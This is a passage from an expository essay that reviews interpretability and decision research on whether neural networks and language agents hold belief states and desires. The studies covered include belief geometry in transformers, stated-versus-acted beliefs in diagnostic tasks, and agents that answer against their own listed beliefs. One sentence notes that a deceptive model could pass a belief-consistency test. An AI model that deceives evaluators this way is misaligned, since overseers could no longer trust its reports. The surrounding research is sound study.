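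The theorem also does not derive desires, since the agent receives its goals from outside. The method works because the observer already knows what the agent is trying to do. An observer who didn't know the goal would face the old problem of inferring beliefs and desires together.

### Belief states in networks trained to predict

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words or other symbols) and predicts the next one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network trained only to do this would develop belief states about whatever produces the sequence.

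They trained transformers on simple hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. One process has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. The network sees only the letters. An ideal observer who knew how the process worked would use Bayes' rule to update three probabilities, one for each hidden state. Together these probabilities are the observer's belief state, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one hidden state. The belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal.

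Shai and colleagues then looked for this pattern in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. They used linear regression to estimate the three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the final layer, and the estimates closely reproduced the fractal.

Shai and colleagues ran several checks, because a regression with 64 numbers to work with might seem able to produce any shape. The pattern appeared gradually during training, so it didn't come just from the network's design. A formula fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states so that each sequence had the wrong one, the formula placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

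A belief state can contain more information than the network needs for its next prediction. Another process in the paper repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Suppose an observer doesn't know where in the cycle the process starts. If she sees 0 and then 1, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it must be 0. If she sees 1 and then 0, the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. The two belief states give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. Shai and colleagues report that the belief states they recovered from transformers contain information about the future beyond the next token.

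This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce something very like the updating part of a control system, because nobody gave the networks the hidden states or Bayes' rule. But the networks only output predictions, so studying them can't show whether an agent with goals would keep its estimates separate from those goals.

A later LessWrong post by the research organisation Simplex, where some of the same researchers work, however, describes transformers trained on processes that take infinitely many ordinary hidden states to describe, but only a few states of a more general, quantum-like kind. The networks represented the smaller description, which doesn't consist of ordinary probabilities. A network can therefore keep the information it needs for prediction without storing a credence for each way things might be.

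### Changing a belief to see whether it matters

An experimenter may be able to decode a belief from a network even if the network doesn't use it. Similarly, a visitor can predict rain from the barometer in a woman's hall even if she never looks at it. The visitor could test whether she relies on it by moving the needle to "Rain" and seeing whether she takes her umbrella. Experimenters can test a network in the same way, by changing the numbers that seem to encode a belief and checking whether the output changes to match.

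Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, ran this test on transformers that predict two interacting automata. Each automaton has hidden states and responds to what the other has just done. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that a predictor can keep a separate belief about each automaton, instead of a joint probability for every combination of their states, without losing any information if the automata start out uncorrelated. If each automaton has three hidden states and one has three possible outputs that the other responds to, the predictor needs at most 10 numbers instead of 26.

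The trained networks did keep separate beliefs. A linear formula recovered the belief about each automaton almost perfectly from a different part of the residual stream. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the pattern that stood for the current belief about one automaton with the pattern for the belief after a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs, so the network was using the inserted pattern. Inserting a blend of the old belief and the new one produced predictions in between.

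The experiment shows that a network can use one belief and hold another separately, which the network trained on sixteen sentences seemed unable to do. But the edits didn't work well for every process tested. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two automata responding to each other, so a network's separate beliefs about two automata don't show that two agents produced the data. And since the predictor has no goals, the experiment only separates beliefs from each other.

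Real text is harder to study because nobody knows the hidden process that produces it. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes in the activity of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. He used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity with a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. He grouped related features and found 13 groups whose activity roughly filled such a shape.

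A triangle can also appear when three features respond to three kinds of text, without the model weighing one possibility against another. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the model's next word better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one set of samples, while none of the three groups of randomly chosen features did.

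Interventions gave weaker results. Levinson pushed the model's activity towards a corner and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. Most of the real groups scored no better than the random ones. The group that scored best seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, and it was the only one to do well on both tests. Even for this group, position predicted the next word better than a single feature only near the corners, and did worse in the middle of the triangle, where the model should be unsure. Levinson calls his findings preliminary, and it remains unclear whether language models represent uncertainty about ordinary text in this way.

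### Accurate beliefs and useful ones

In principle, the exact belief state is always enough for an agent to choose its actions well. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the agent receives only a compressed version of it. A fixed program estimates the hidden state with a large set of weighted guesses. An encoder turns these guesses into a short list of numbers, and a policy learns to act on the list. Gupta and colleagues compared encoders on eight tasks, keeping the estimating program and the learning method the same.

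A simple summary of a belief can lose information that matters. Suppose one helmsman believes his boat is either exactly 1 unit to the left of its course or exactly 1 unit to the right, with equal probability. Another has a bell-shaped belief centred on the course, with a variance of 1. An encoder that kept only the mean and variance would pass the same numbers, 0 and 1, to both men's policies. But if there are rocks 1 unit to either side of the course, the first man's belief implies that he is certainly on them, while the second's implies that he probably isn't.

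Gupta and colleagues found that the best encoder is not always the one that lets a decoder reconstruct the belief most accurately. An accurate encoding can still be a poor basis for action, because it may preserve details that don't matter for the task. Training the encoder to predict something relevant to the task sometimes helped a great deal, but it could also do harm by discarding the uncertainty that the policy needed for choosing when to look for more information.

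This result makes decoding a less reliable measure of what a capable agent knows. Like the woman who could remember only "high" or "low", an agent with limited capacity may do better with a summary that fits its task than with a faithful copy of the belief state. So even if an experimenter can't reconstruct the whole belief state from the agent, it may still have kept everything it needs for its task.

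### What language models say and what they choose

Language models can state their beliefs in words, but a stated probability might have no connection to what a model does. To check, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, described patients to a model and asked how likely each was to have a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

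When Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker ran a similar test on people, they had to assume that the players wanted money. The only assumption Yamin and colleagues make about the model's values is that the value of a diagnosis depends solely on whether the patient has the condition. Without this restriction, any behaviour would fit, because the model could value giving whatever diagnosis it gives, just as the woman might love obeying her card. The stated belief can explain the choices only if two conditions hold.

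*The belief must be complete.* Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model then diagnoses the disease in 20 patients. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about these patients, about 6 of those 20 should have the disease. If 15 have it, the model's diagnoses used information that its stated probability left out.

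*The belief must guide action.* As the stated probability of the condition rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient has it. Yamin and colleagues check whether any set of values would produce this shift.

They prove that if both conditions hold, the choices exactly match those of some roughly rational agent who holds the stated belief. This does not establish that the model itself holds the belief, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also meet the conditions.

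Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025, on four diagnostic tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though usually by a small amount. Using the model's choice along with its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. The second condition clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one.

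For the better models, a stated probability is a useful but incomplete guide to what the model will do. The models' probabilities were also often inconsistent with each other. A patient's overall chance of illness should equal the average of the chances given each possible further finding, weighted by how likely that finding is. The models departed from this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor did. Models whose choices matched their beliefs well did not necessarily follow the rule well, so a belief can guide action without being part of a coherent set of probabilities.

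### Acting against a stated belief

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger mismatch in models that had to gather evidence. In one puzzle, an object is under one of four cups. The model can lift a cup or submit an answer, and before each action it lists the answers it still considers possible. After lifting two cups without finding the object, it might write that the object could be under cup 2 or cup 4, and then submit cup 4.

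Sin and colleagues tested three models on three sets of puzzles, with instructions to wait until the evidence settled the matter before submitting an answer. Before training, when the evidence was insufficient and a model had listed several possible answers, it still submitted one on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the puzzles.

The simulator contains the rules of each puzzle, so it can compute the exact belief state. Sin and colleagues used this state to reward the models for continuing on turns when several answers were still possible and for answering once only one remained. The reward did not depend on what the models wrote about their beliefs. After training, the models submitted an answer on only 0.1% to 2.2% of these turns, and they solved more puzzles.

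The trained models did better mainly because they waited for more evidence before answering. Their written beliefs did not become consistently more accurate, and with the same amount of evidence their answers were no more accurate than before. Training therefore changed how the models acted on their beliefs much more than it changed the beliefs, as one would expect if the two were at least partly separable. The separation was incomplete, because the trained models also settled on a single answer too early less often.

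It is less clear that the untrained models were acting *against* their beliefs. If a model wanted strongly enough to avoid further steps, it would have a reason to guess between two cups, just as the deaf woman at the two doors had a reason not to listen again. On that reading, the model acts on its belief, and training changes what it wants. The experimenters could compute what the model should believe but not how much it wanted to avoid another step, so the behaviour fits either description.

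### Why desires are harder to find

The same difficulty affects the search for desires inside a system. Shai and colleagues knew what shape to look for because Bayes' rule determines what an ideal observer of a given process should believe. No similar rule determines what a system should want, so an experimenter looking for desires has to start by guessing what they are or put a goal in the system herself.

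In most of this work, the goal comes from the experimenters or plays no role. Richens and colleagues give the agent its goals as inputs. The transformers studied by Shai's and Ehrlich's teams only make predictions. Yamin and colleagues show that some set of values would fit a model's choices, but they don't look for those values inside the model. The CoinRun experiments come closer, but they too rely on behaviour and don't show that a program stores its goal separately from its representation of the level.

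*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) makes the most direct case that some AI systems have desires as well as beliefs. It discusses "language agents", which combine a language model with a written memory. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent starts with a description of its job, relationships and goals. It adds its observations to its memory, and the language model uses the memory to plan the agent's day. One agent, whose description included planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in the town and asked what activities they would like.

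Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's beliefs with statements in its memory and its desires with sentences stating what it desires. They argue that most philosophical theories would count these as real beliefs and desires. Interpretivists would, because the party explains many conversations that otherwise have little in common. A theory that requires conscious feeling might not, and on Schwitzgebel's view an agent without conscious experience would be at most a borderline case of a believer.

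The agent's beliefs and desires are separate sentences because its designers wrote it that way. An experimenter could delete only the sentence about the party from the agent's memory. If the agent then stopped sending invitations, that would show that the sentence worked as a desire in this agent. It wouldn't show whether an agent must store its goals separately to plan a party, or whether the language model that processes the sentence stores its knowledge separately from any goals of its own.
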